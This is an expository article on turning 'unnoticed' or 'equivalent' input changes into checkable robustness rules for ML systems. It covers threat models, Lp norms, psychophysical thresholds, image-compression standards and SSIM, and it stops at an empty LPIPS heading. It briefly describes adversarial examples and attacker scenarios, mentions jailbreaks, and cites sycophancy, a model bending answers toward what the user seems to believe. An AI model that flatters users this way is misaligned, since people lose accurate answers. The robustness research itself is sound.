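# Formalizing imperceptible and acceptable change: what research on perceptual metrics teaches about specification

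## What a rule about unnoticed or equivalent changes has to state

Developers of machine-learning systems usually want the output to stay the same when the input changes in a way that does not matter. Two such rules are common. An image classifier should give a picture the same label after a change nobody would notice, and an assistant built on a language model should treat two equivalent requests alike.

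Systems break both rules. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes. Its answer changed to no when they shifted the image two pixels to the left, wrapping the lost columns around to the right edge, and also when they reworded the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

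People can follow the two rules as stated, but to test a system against them or train it to obey them, someone has to replace "nobody would notice" and "equivalent" with conditions that a computer can check. A complete version needs a reference (the original image or text), a distance (a function that measures how different two inputs are), a threshold (the largest distance that still counts as no real change), the behavior that must stay fixed, and a claim about whether the rule must hold on average or in the worst case. The distance need not be a metric in the mathematical sense. For example, it may give a different number when the two inputs are swapped. The table fills in the five parts for one possible version of each rule.

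| Part | Image classifier | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A test photograph | A patient's message |
| Distance | Largest change to any single pixel value | 0 if physicians judge that a rewrite describes the same case, otherwise 1 |
| Threshold | 8, on a scale from 0 to 255 | 0 |
| Fixed behavior | The predicted category | The advice on whether to see a doctor in person |
| Claim | No allowed change may alter the answer | The advice rarely changes across a sample of rewrites |

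Write f for the system, x for the reference, x′ for a changed version, d for the distance and ε for the threshold. The general form of the rule, in its worst-case version, is then:

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

This is a kind of invariance, which means giving the same output when the input changes in a specified way. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines invariance using a transformation g instead of a distance: f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x, where g might be a one-pixel shift or a paraphrase. This definition needs no d or ε, but it covers only the changes that someone has listed.

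Both rules began with a person's judgment, but neither formula mentions it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make this judgment explicit by calling the source of the correct label the oracle, which in practice is a panel of people. The general form makes sense only if the oracle would give every x′ within the threshold the same label as x. Where that assumption fails, a system can satisfy the formula and still be wrong.

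### Adversarial examples and threat models

Much of the research on such rules grew out of a discovery that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that a hardly perceptible change to an image, chosen to increase a network's prediction error as much as possible, could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

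Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and use the term in two senses. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use it broadly for any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In the narrow sense, which Tramèr and colleagues define formally, an adversarial example is an image that lies within distance ε of a correctly classified image but receives a different label from the model. Such an image is therefore a counterexample to the general form above.

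A threat model specifies what an attacker may do, and therefore which inputs count as fair counterexamples. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals (any error, or one particular error), knowledge (the model's full workings, or only its answers) and capabilities. They argue that capabilities must be limited, because an attacker who can do anything could corrupt the model's own parameters or paint over the picture, and no defense would survive. For images, this limit is usually a set of permitted changes. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) treats a threat model as a function that takes images and returns the altered images an attacker may submit. Choosing a distance measure and a threshold is one way to define that set.

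### Lp norms and a row of four pixels

The usual distances for images are Lp norms, a family of measures computed value by value. A grayscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. For two images x and x′, the Lp distance is

‖x − x′‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Three members of the family are used most, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8 lets an attacker alter every pixel by up to 8 levels. L0 counts the pixels that differ. (Carlini and Wagner scale pixel values from 0 to 1, which divides every L2 and L-infinity figure below by 255.) They adopted these norms because earlier work had used them, and added that no distance perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it.

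A norm such as L2 can give a larger distance for a change that viewers miss than for one they notice. Shifting a row of four pixels with values 0, 255, 0, 255 by one pixel gives 255, 0, 255, 0. Every pixel changes by 255, so the L2 distance is √(4 × 255²) = 510. If the row belongs to a fine texture, such as a woven fabric seen from far away, a viewer may see no difference. Turning one pixel white in a plain black patch gives an L2 distance of only 255, but the white dot can be plainly visible.

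An L2 threshold loose enough to permit the shift would therefore also permit the dot, and as many as four of them. Changing the norm does not help, because L0 gives 4 for the shift and 1 for the dot, and L-infinity gives 255 for both. The mismatch also grows with image size. In a 224-by-224-pixel image with the same stripes, a one-pixel shift has an L2 distance of 57,120, which is 224 times that of the dot. Stripes are an extreme case, but Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about ordinary photographs, where people barely notice a one-pixel shift even though it is large in any Lp norm for most images.

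Different norms can also rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 gray image by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of 1,792, about seven times that of the white dot. The L-infinity distance is 8 for the brightening and 255 for the dot. Writing "a small change" into a rule therefore doesn't specify which of these two changes is smaller.

### The behavior that must stay fixed

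For a classifier, the rule f(x′) = f(x) requires the label to stay the same after the change. It does not require the label to be right, so a model that always answers "cat" satisfies it. Many researchers therefore start only from inputs that the model gets right, or measure accuracy instead of constancy, but these are different tests. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that shifting images sideways turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy alone would have shown only a net loss of 76 correct answers.

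Some changes to an image should alter the answer. Whether a given change should do so depends on the question as well as the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated their test images by 30 degrees, and note that this should not affect whether there is an elephant in the room but could well affect whether the ball on the left is blue.

Strict equality is unworkable for assistants, since two good replies to the same request seldom match word for word. Pres and colleagues use a looser rule, in which a relation between two inputs implies a relation between the two outputs. Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to bend its answers toward what the user seems to believe. If two inputs are semantically equivalent except that they reveal different user preferences, the outputs must be semantically equivalent too. This rule states what people want more faithfully, but "semantically equivalent"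 now appears in the conditions on both inputs and outputs, and somebody still has to decide when it applies.

### On average or in the worst case

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) separates two easily confused claims about a model's robustness. The average-case claim is about how likely the model is to keep its answer under a random change, with each change drawn roughly as often as it occurs in the world. The benchmark tests this with, among other things, images that slide across the frame one pixel at a time. The worst-case claim is that no permitted change will alter the answer.

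The failure rate over random changes can be much lower than the failure rate under the worst change. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an adversary who searches for it may find it directly. The two rates differ even for short lists of harmless-looking changes. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, 8% of the shifted copies changed the answer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but 19% of the images had at least one shift that did so. For a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, Wani and colleagues report that 6.2% of shifted copies changed the answer and 16.8% of images had at least one such shift. Across all the changes they tested, the figures were 7.9% and 37.6%, though these include copies with misleading text laid over the picture, which anyone would notice.

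These at-least-once rates are only lower bounds on the worst case, because the tests applied only a fixed list of changes to each image. The contrast is starker when the shift is the most damaging one for each image. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a baseline classifier kept its answer on 83.7% of images after a random shift, but its accuracy fell from 70.4% on unshifted images to 50.9% under the worst shift.

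Most published robustness figures combine the two promises. Tramèr and colleagues define robust error as the share of images for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong label, which is a worst case over changes and an average over images. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, a low robust error therefore does not guarantee anything about the next photograph.

### What an attacker may change

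So far, every permitted input has been a small change to a reference. Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of freedom an attacker might have, of which allowing only small changes is the most restrictive.

With an indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker is given an image and may make only changes that a person cannot detect. The altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues are the standard example, although Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling real attack that required undetectable changes. A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given item, but the change may be obvious. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film it from a television screen to evade automatic detection, and viewers will accept this as long as they can watch the fight.

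The remaining three have no given starting point. An attacker limited to non-suspicious input can make anything that a person would take for genuine, such as a television advertisement whose innocent-sounding audio makes a voice assistant unlock the house. Content-constrained input has to carry some payload. For example, a spammer may write any email that delivers their advertisement. Input is unconstrained when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition, because nobody is there to object to what the thief holds up to the camera.

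Only the indistinguishable and content-preserving cases fit the general form, because only they supply an x to measure from. The same difference appears with language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast image attacks with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. If an altered picture of a cat is labeled a dog, that is a failure only if the picture still shows a cat, so the definition has to limit the change. With jailbreaks, a harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt was, and researchers almost always leave the prompt unlimited.

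### Unnoticed, unchanged in content, equivalent, acceptable

Even when there is an original to compare against, "a change that does not matter" can mean several things, and a distance that suits one meaning may be useless for another. An imperceptible change is one that a viewer cannot detect, which depends on the viewer and on how long they may look. Having the same content is a weaker condition, because a visible change can leave the content the same. For text, the relevant condition is equivalence in meaning, since even one swapped word is usually visible to anyone who compares the two versions.

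Equivalence in meaning tends to depend on the task. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a rewritten exam question as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. A typo meets that standard, and 99.8% of the rewrites they checked kept all the crucial information. Yet on six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or stray spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3.

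The standard is harder to define in medicine. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' cases to change the gender or tone, then compared language models' advice with physicians'. Among cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. Selecting cases this way partly explains the physicians' stability, so the models' losses are more informative. The researchers also warn that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove two descriptions clinically equivalent. For example, two patients can need an appointment for different reasons.

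Acceptability for a purpose can be a far more lenient standard than imperceptibility. Flint (2012), in *Determining optimal medical image compression*, asked physicians to compare medical scans with JPEG versions, where a lower quality setting means heavier compression. The physicians could not reliably tell the two apart at settings from 50 to 95, and on average they judged the images clinically compromised only below about 23. Between about 23 and 50, some physicians could see the damage but did not think it mattered.

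Dentistry has separate thresholds for seeing a color difference and for accepting one, because a crown should match the teeth beside it. *Validation of a Hyperspectral Imaging System for Color Measurement* uses thresholds recommended in a technical report of the International Organization for Standardization. On CIEDE2000, a standard scale of color difference, half of observers see a mismatch at 0.8, and half still accept one at 1.8. In *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs*, twenty dentists and twenty patients judged pairs of ceramic samples. The two groups began to see differences at almost the same point on that scale, 2.29 for dentists and 2.27 for patients, but patients accepted differences up to 2.83 and dentists only up to 2.41. Both groups' thresholds for seeing a difference were nearly three times the recommended 0.8.

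## How people's ability to notice a difference is measured

Thresholds like those for tooth color come from experiments in which people look at pairs of samples and report what they see. These experiments belong to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Anyone who writes "a change nobody would notice" into a rule needs psychophysical methods to choose ε, and the resulting value depends heavily on how the experimenters ask the question.

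### Yes-or-no questions and forced choices

The simplest experiment shows people an original and a changed picture and asks whether they see a difference. But two people who see equally well may answer differently because one of them is readier to say yes. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* separates this readiness from sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). Sensitivity is the average gap between the internal signals that two stimuli produce in an observer, measured in units of the random variation in those signals. The chance of a yes is

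P(yes) = 1 − Φ(λ − d′),

where λ is the strength of signal the observer requires before saying yes, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose two observers both have a d′ of 1. A cautious one, who says yes to 10% of identical pairs, will say yes to 39% of the changed ones. An eager one, who says yes to 30% of identical pairs, will say yes to 68%.

A two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test largely avoids this problem. The observer sees two options, only one of which contains the change, and must pick which one. Guessing yields 50% correct answers on average, and caution no longer lowers the score.

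Experimenters repeat the test with changes of different sizes and plot the share of correct answers against size. The result is the psychometric function, usually an S-shaped curve that rises from 50% toward 100%. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, describe it with a Weibull function, a standard S-shaped formula. If t is the size of change that gives 75% correct, their formula simplifies to

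P(correct) = 1 − ½ · 2^(−(x/t)^β),

where x is the size of the change and β sets the steepness. The threshold t leaves out a good deal. With β = 1, observers still score 65% on a change half the size of the threshold, but with β = 3 they score only 54%. Two kinds of distortion with the same threshold can therefore differ in how often people notice the smaller changes that the threshold permits.

Measuring the whole curve may take more than 100 trials at each of five or more sizes of change, so many researchers use a staircase to find a single point on it. A common version makes the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after every mistake. It settles at the size where a person has a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row, which means they answer correctly √0.5, or 70.7%, of the time instead of 75%.

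### The just noticeable difference

A standard model links the forced-choice score to sensitivity. Each option produces a signal that varies randomly from one look to the next, with a standard deviation of 1. The signal averages 0 for the unchanged option and d′ for the changed one, and the observer picks whichever is larger. The difference between two independent signals has a standard deviation of √2, so

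P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2).

A score of 75% means that d′ = 0.674 × √2, or about 0.95, since Φ(0.674) = 0.75. Some researchers prefer the round number d′ = 1, which corresponds to 76% under the formula in White and Burge (2025), *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*.

The just noticeable difference (JND) is the size of change at which observers reach a chosen score, often 75% because that is halfway between guessing (50%) and perfection. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AIC Assessment of image coding* (2026), an international standard for judging compressed images, also describes one JND as a 50% detection rate. The two descriptions agree if an observer sees the change on half the trials and guesses on the rest, since half of those guesses will be right.

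People notice a change of one JND about half the time, and they notice smaller changes gradually less often. On the scale in the standard, P(correct) = Φ(0.6745 × d) for a difference of d JNDs, which gives 63% for half a JND, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that allows changes of up to one JND is therefore much looser than one that allows only changes nobody would notice.

The same score can stand for different detection rates. *ASTEROID*, which describes a test of depth vision on a 3D tablet, points out that scoring 75% correct requires a stronger signal with four options than with two. If observers guess whenever they see nothing, they must detect the change on two thirds of trials to score 75% with four options, but on only half of trials with two. Other researchers count people instead of trials. In *The effect of display brightness and viewing distance*, Mikhailiuk, Ye and Mantiuk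 (2021) set their threshold at the compression level where 25% of observers can see the damage. They chose a figure below one half so the threshold would reflect the most attentive viewers.

### What moves the threshold

The smallest change people can notice depends on the starting level. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (Duanmu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives Weber's law for brightness as ΔL/L = C, where L is the background brightness, ΔL is the smallest noticeable increase and C is a constant. If C were 2%, a patch with a brightness of 100 units would have to brighten by 2 units for people to notice, while a patch of 10 units would need only 0.2. Ordinary pixel values partly account for this because they represent dark tones in smaller steps of light.

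Lp norms do not account for masking, in which one pattern hides another. Duanmu and colleagues show a photograph with noise of equal strength everywhere, and the noise is harder to see on a patterned scarf and tablecloth than on a face. An Lp norm is the same wherever the noise falls. Viewing distance also affects what people notice. Sensitivity peaks at about four cycles of light and dark per degree of the visual field, and doubling the distance turns four cycles per degree into eight, which people see less well.

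Mikhailiuk and colleagues measured some of these effects with 19 observers and 20 images. They used a bright screen and one as dim as a dimmed phone, seen from 40 and 80 centimeters. Image quality had to be highest on the bright screen at the short distance. Brightness seemed to matter more than distance, though how much it mattered varied from image to image. For one image, the observers disagreed more than usual about the threshold, perhaps because they had spotted the damage in different places, such as the sky, the trees or the people.

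Making differences easier to see can halve the measured threshold. In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) asked online workers which of two compressed versions of a picture differed more from the original. In the plain test, workers held a button to swap the original in and out. The boosted test doubled the size of the pictures and the pixel errors, and alternated between the original and compressed versions ten times a second. Workers reached 75% correct at distortion level 4 in the plain test and near level 2 in the boosted one, averaged over five pictures and five compression methods.

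The same experiment shows how much workers' motivation matters. Testolina and colleagues included easy questions that compared the original with its most distorted version, and discarded any batch of answers with less than 70% of these correct. That removed 47% of the batches. Before this filtering, workers who saw two identical pictures tended to answer "right" rather than "left". Afterward, the preference disappeared.

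Lapses of attention also raise the measured threshold, even for people who see well. Witton and colleagues report that trained adults rarely lapse on as many as 5% of trials, whereas children aged 7 to 12 failed 19% of easy ones. Someone who guesses on 19% of trials has to score 81% on the others to reach 75% overall. By the formula above, that requires a d′ of 1.23 instead of 0.95. If d′ grows in proportion to the change, the measured threshold will be 29% too high.

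People's answers vary with the image as well as from person to person. White and Burge had three observers judge depth in thousands of small patches of natural scenes, and each observer judged every pair twice. Much of the variation in their answers came from the patches themselves, and it affected all three observers in very similar ways. A formula computed from the image alone may therefore be able to predict what a typical person will miss, at least when the viewing conditions are fixed.

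### Chains of unnoticed changes

An equivalence relation, such as "has the same birthday as", divides items into separate groups. Every item is related to itself, the order of the two items does not matter, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. "Not noticeably different" fails the last condition. If three stimuli are at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on some scale, and the threshold for noticing a difference is 1, the middle one matches each of the others, but the two ends are 1.2 apart and do not match.

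The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce analyzed such cases in a theory of preference, *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He imagines a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Between these are cups that each have a hundredth of a cube more than the last, making 401 cups in all. The person cannot tell neighboring cups apart and so has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

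Luce called this structure a semiorder. Each item has a number u, and item a ranks above item b only if u(a) > u(b) + 1. Items at most 1 apart are tied, so a can be tied with b, and b with c, even when a ranks above c. But if a ranks above b and b ranks above c, then a and c are more than 2 apart, so no fourth item can be tied with both a and c.

Real observers do not have such a sharp threshold. If the scale is in JNDs, they would score about 66% when comparing 0 with 0.6 or 0.6 with 1.2, and about 79% when comparing 0 with 1.2. The differences still add up, so after ten steps of 0.6 in the same direction, the first and last stimuli are 6 JNDs apart and hardly anyone would confuse them.

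Isoranta, Blåsten and colleagues (2026) built chains of this kind for *Mathematical framework for perception-driven parameter choice in image denoising*. They started from a noisy photograph and smoothed it more and more, in steps small enough to keep a computed similarity index between neighbors at 0.990 or higher out of 1. One chain had 22 images and ran from plainly grainy to plainly blurred. In a pilot study, they asked people which nearby images looked similar and used the answers to estimate a JND. Eight images covered the same range in just noticeable steps, so one noticeable step equaled an average of three original steps.

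An editor who checks each new version of a picture only against the previous one can therefore pass every check and still end up with an obvious change. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

The general form f(x′) = f(x) has a related problem if it applies to every possible image x. A computer can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog through steps that are each smaller than ε. The rule would require the label to stay the same at every step, so the cat and the dog would share a label. To avoid this, developers have to apply the rule only around chosen references, such as clear photographs, and no image may lie within ε of two references that need different labels. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality (going by way of a third point is never shorter), it is enough to keep references with different labels more than 2ε apart.

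### Similarity between things that plainly differ

A JND only tells us whether people can see a difference. Many rules also need to say how similar two visibly different inputs are, and the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that such judgments do not behave like distances. People rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features:

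s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here s(a, b) is how similar a is to b, A and B are their sets of features, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise the similarity and distinctive ones lower it. If people give more weight to the distinctive features of the first item (α > β), a little-known country will seem more similar to a well-known one than the other way around.

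Similarity judgments also depend on the available options. When Tversky asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% of people chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. Another group saw Norway in place of Poland, and 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. People could group Poland with Hungary as communist countries, or Norway with Sweden as Nordic ones, leaving the third country to match with Austria.

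No symmetric distance can reproduce the first result, and no distance that depends only on the two items can explain the second. Context effects also occur in simple visual tasks. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which people quickly find a Q among many Os but are slow to find an O among many Qs. Printing the letters in bold makes the slow search much easier. Context effects could also matter for the human judgments behind LPIPS, a learned image distance, because people made those judgments by choosing which of two altered image patches was closer to an original.

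Several psychologists have replied that distances can still represent similarity with some additions. Carol Krumhansl (1978) kept an ordinary distance but added a term for how crowded the space is around each item, with different weights for the two items, which allows for both asymmetry and effects of context. Robert Nosofsky (1991) argued that many asymmetries reflect a bias toward particular items, which researchers can model separately from similarity. Asymmetry is also less of a problem for rules about changed inputs, because the reference and the changed version have fixed roles and the distance can be measured in one direction only. Context is harder to deal with, since the people who supply the judgments may have seen different alternatives from those present when the rule is applied.

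The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more basic objection in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argued that saying two things are similar means little until someone specifies in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by shape and color, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination and owner. Counting shared properties does not solve the problem, because if any set of things counts as a property, every pair in a world of n things shares the same number of properties, 2^(n−2). In a world of three things, for example, each pair shares exactly two properties, belonging to that pair and belonging to all three. No pair is more alike than any other until someone decides which properties count.

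The weights in a distance formula determine which respects count towards similarity, even if the designer never considered the question. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner accept that things are similar only in particular respects, but reply that people settle on those respects in systematic ways while comparing things. If so, researchers can study and predict which respects people will use. A detection test avoids most of the difficulty of choosing respects, since any visible difference counts.

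Engineers can also specify the respect in which images are compared. ISO/IEC separates fidelity, which is closeness to the source image, from appeal, which is how pleasing an image looks. Removing noise from a photograph may increase its appeal but cannot increase its fidelity. *Quantifying image quality in graphics* describes a looser standard used by computer graphics researchers, called visual equivalence. Two images can differ visibly and still be equivalent if people judge the shapes and materials of the objects to be the same and cannot tell, side by side, which image is closer to the reference.

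### Why a failure to detect proves little

Suppose observers in a forced-choice test get 55 out of 100 right. This result doesn't settle whether they can see the change. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 18% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, and a true rate of 65% would mean that people detect the change on 30% of trials. A small or careless experiment is especially likely to find no difference, so anyone who wants to call a change imperceptible has an incentive to run one.

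Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the experimenters choose a margin, the largest effect they are willing to ignore. They test whether the data rule out an effect that large. If the margin is 60% correct, a score of 55 out of 100 doesn't rule it out, because a true rate of 60% would produce a score that low or lower about 18% of the time. With 550 out of 1,000, that chance falls below 0.1%, so they can conclude that the true rate is under 60%.

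Those 550 correct answers would also show that people do better than guessing, because the chance of getting at least that many by guessing is below 0.1%. People can therefore detect the change, but not often enough to exceed the margin. For measurements that can err in either direction, such as the dose a generic drug delivers compared with the original, researchers set a margin on each side and run two one-sided tests. In both cases, someone has to choose the margin by deciding how much detection or difference is acceptable, because statistical tests don't determine it.

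An average can also hide observers who reliably see a change. If nine observers out of ten guess and the tenth sees the change every time, the group will score 55%. The same score could come from a change that is invisible in nine pictures and obvious in the tenth. A rule meant to guarantee that nobody will notice a change would need results for each observer and each picture, with enough trials to test them separately.

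### "Visually lossless" as the result of a test

Engineers who compress images face this problem whenever they call a method "visually lossless", meaning that it discards data without a visible loss. Allison, Brunnström and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on the definition of visually lossless quality*, found no widely accepted definition. They suggest there may be no single right one, and propose levels of visually lossless quality that depend on the test used. The Video Quality Experts Group has a project on the question, and its *Visually Lossless Quality Analysis (VLQA)* lists defining the term as one of two key missions.

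*Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation* (ISO/IEC, 2015), also known as ISO/IEC 29170-2 or JPEG AIC-2, is an international standard that defines "visually lossless" by a test procedure. It covers light compression of the kind used between a computer and its screen. A system counts as visually lossless if it reaches a preset quality level in a forced-choice test, under stated viewing conditions and with a particular set of images. One version of the test shows still images, and the other rapidly alternates the original with the compressed version so that differences flicker. The standard does not prescribe the images, but it warns that the choice affects the result. It also treats the observer's age as relevant.

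ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation* (2020), an amendment, normally limits observers to 4 seconds per pair of images. It bases the viewing distance on the screen's size and resolution. For video, evaluators are instructed to look for places where compression has visibly damaged the picture and to crop the test material around them. This makes the test harsher than one on random clips, but the evaluators still look only at the errors that the compression method happens to make.

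JPEG AIC-3, the February 2026 standard, replaces pass or fail with a scale. It defines visually lossless quality as 0 to 1 JND in the flicker test and can measure fractions of a JND within that range. Observers see two compressed versions of a picture and say which differs more from the original. 80% of the answers come from boosted comparisons like those of Testolina and colleagues, and the other 20% come from plain comparisons. Analysts use the plain answers to convert the boosted results back to normal viewing.

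A result on this scale may not apply to other kinds of change. ISO/IEC limits the method to compression distortions and says it may not suit others, such as those from cameras or rendering. The underlying model also assumes that perceived quality varies by the same amount for every picture, which ISO/IEC considers reasonable for slight compression damage but not for every use. We can't safely assume either condition holds for adversarial examples, whose changes come from a search for a model's mistakes.

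Running such tests on every new image would be impractical, so a fourth part of the standard will specify formulas to predict their results. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, prepared 9,618 compressed versions of 70 pictures for developing and comparing these formulas. The versions are about 0.2 JND apart according to an existing formula, but the human ratings that could confirm this spacing are not yet available.

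## Image distances and how well they match human data

A formula that predicted the results of such tests would let developers check a threshold on millions of images without a panel of viewers. Engineers have proposed dozens of these formulas, called perceptual metrics, which are distances meant to predict how different two images seem to people. Some compare pixels or local patterns, while others simulate human vision or use features from a neural network. They are also based on different human data, and a metric that predicts one kind of judgment well can fail on another.

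### Mean squared error

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

MSE(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where m is the number of pixels. This is the squared L2 distance divided by m, so MSE and L2 always rank changes to the same image in the same order. Engineers often convert MSE to peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match:

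PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

No human data went into either formula. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the white dot discussed earlier gives a PSNR of 47 decibels, while brightening every pixel by 8 levels gives 30. By PSNR, the brightening is the much larger change, although the dot may be easier to see.

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, showed that images with nearly the same MSE can differ in visible quality. They altered a photograph of boats in five ways, each adjusted to give an MSE of about 210. The version with stretched contrast still looked very good, whereas the blurred and heavily compressed versions had permanently lost detail. They acknowledged that MSE is simple to compute and convenient for optimization, which helps explain why it has remained in use.

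### SSIM: luminance, contrast and structure

Wang and colleagues proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) as an alternative. They assumed that human vision is adapted to extract the structure of a scene, and that this structure does not depend on lighting. SSIM therefore compares small patches of the two images in three separate ways.

Let μ and μ′ be the average pixel values of the two patches, σ and σ′ their standard deviations, and cov their covariance, which measures whether the same pixels are light or dark in both. The three comparisons are

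luminance: l = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure: s = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃).

The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, Wang and colleagues set C₁ to about 6.5 and C₂ to about 58.5, with C₃ = C₂/2. Multiplying the three terms gives

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2cov + C₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)].

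The program computes this in an 11-by-11-pixel window around each point, giving more weight to the center, and averages the results. Identical images score 1, and a patch with a reversed pattern can score below 0.

The luminance term roughly follows Weber's law. Brightening a plain gray patch by 8 levels gives a score of 0.997 if the patch starts at level 100, but 0.85 if it starts at level 10. The contrast term behaves a little like masking. Raising a patch's standard deviation by 5 lowers the term to 0.93 if the standard deviation starts at 10, but only to 0.996 if it starts at 50. The structure term is close to the ordinary correlation between the two patches, so uniform changes in brightness or contrast don't affect it.

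On the boat photographs, SSIM was 0.99 for the brightened version, 0.92 for the one with stretched contrast, 0.77 for the one with scattered black and white pixels, 0.71 for the blurred one and 0.69 for the compressed one. This order fits the pictures' appearance much better than MSE, which was the same for all five.

SSIM is still too sensitive to small shifts. When the stripes from the earlier example move by one pixel, their pattern reverses, so the structure term and the whole index fall to almost −1, even if a viewer cannot see the change. The white dot is easy to see, but it affects only the 121 windows that contain it, so the average SSIM over a 224-by-224 image stays above 0.997.

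Something similar happens with ordinary photographs. Duanmu and colleagues made several altered versions of a picture, each with an MSE of 300. The SSIM score was 0.64 for a version shifted vertically and 0.43 for a rotated one, both lower than the 0.74 for a version damaged by JPEG compression.

Wang and colleagues tested SSIM, which they had not fitted to human ratings, on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each version. On every measure of agreement, SSIM matched their ratings better than three other metrics: PSNR, an earlier version of SSIM, and a well-known model of human vision. Before computing SSIM, the researchers halved the height and width of each image, which removed some of the finest detail. All the damage came from two compression methods, so the test doesn't show how well SSIM matches human ratings of shifts,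 dots or adversarial changes.

### Predictors built on models of early vision

An older approach starts from the psychophysical experiments described in the previous section and simulates the first stages of human vision. Duanmu and colleagues describe the usual steps. A program first aligns the two images and may convert pixel values into amounts of light. It then adjusts for the contrast sensitivity function (CSF), which describes how sensitive people are to patterns of different fineness. Next, it splits each image into channels, each for patterns of a particular size and orientation, imitating neurons in the primary visual cortex.

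Within each channel, the program divides the difference between the images by the smallest difference people would notice there, allowing for masking by the surrounding pattern, which gives the errors in JNDs. It then combines the errors from all places and channels into one number with the Lp formula, applied to estimated visibility instead of raw pixel values. The designer chooses the exponent, here written γ and usually between 1 and 4, and this choice can change which image counts as worse. If one image has 100 errors of 1 JND each and another has a single error of 10 JNDs, their totals with γ = 1 are 100 and 10, so the first counts as worse. With γ = 2, they tie at 10. With γ = 4, the first scores 3.2 and the second still scores 10, so the second counts as worse.

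The human data behind these models come mainly from tests with simple patterns such as spots, bars and gratings. Wang and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to photographs, which combine many such patterns. They also pointed out that a threshold marks where people begin to see an error, not how bad a plainly visible error looks, and that a visible change need not make a picture worse. These last two objections matter for predicting quality, but less for a rule about unnoticed changes, which needs only the threshold.

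### LPIPS and the judgments behind it

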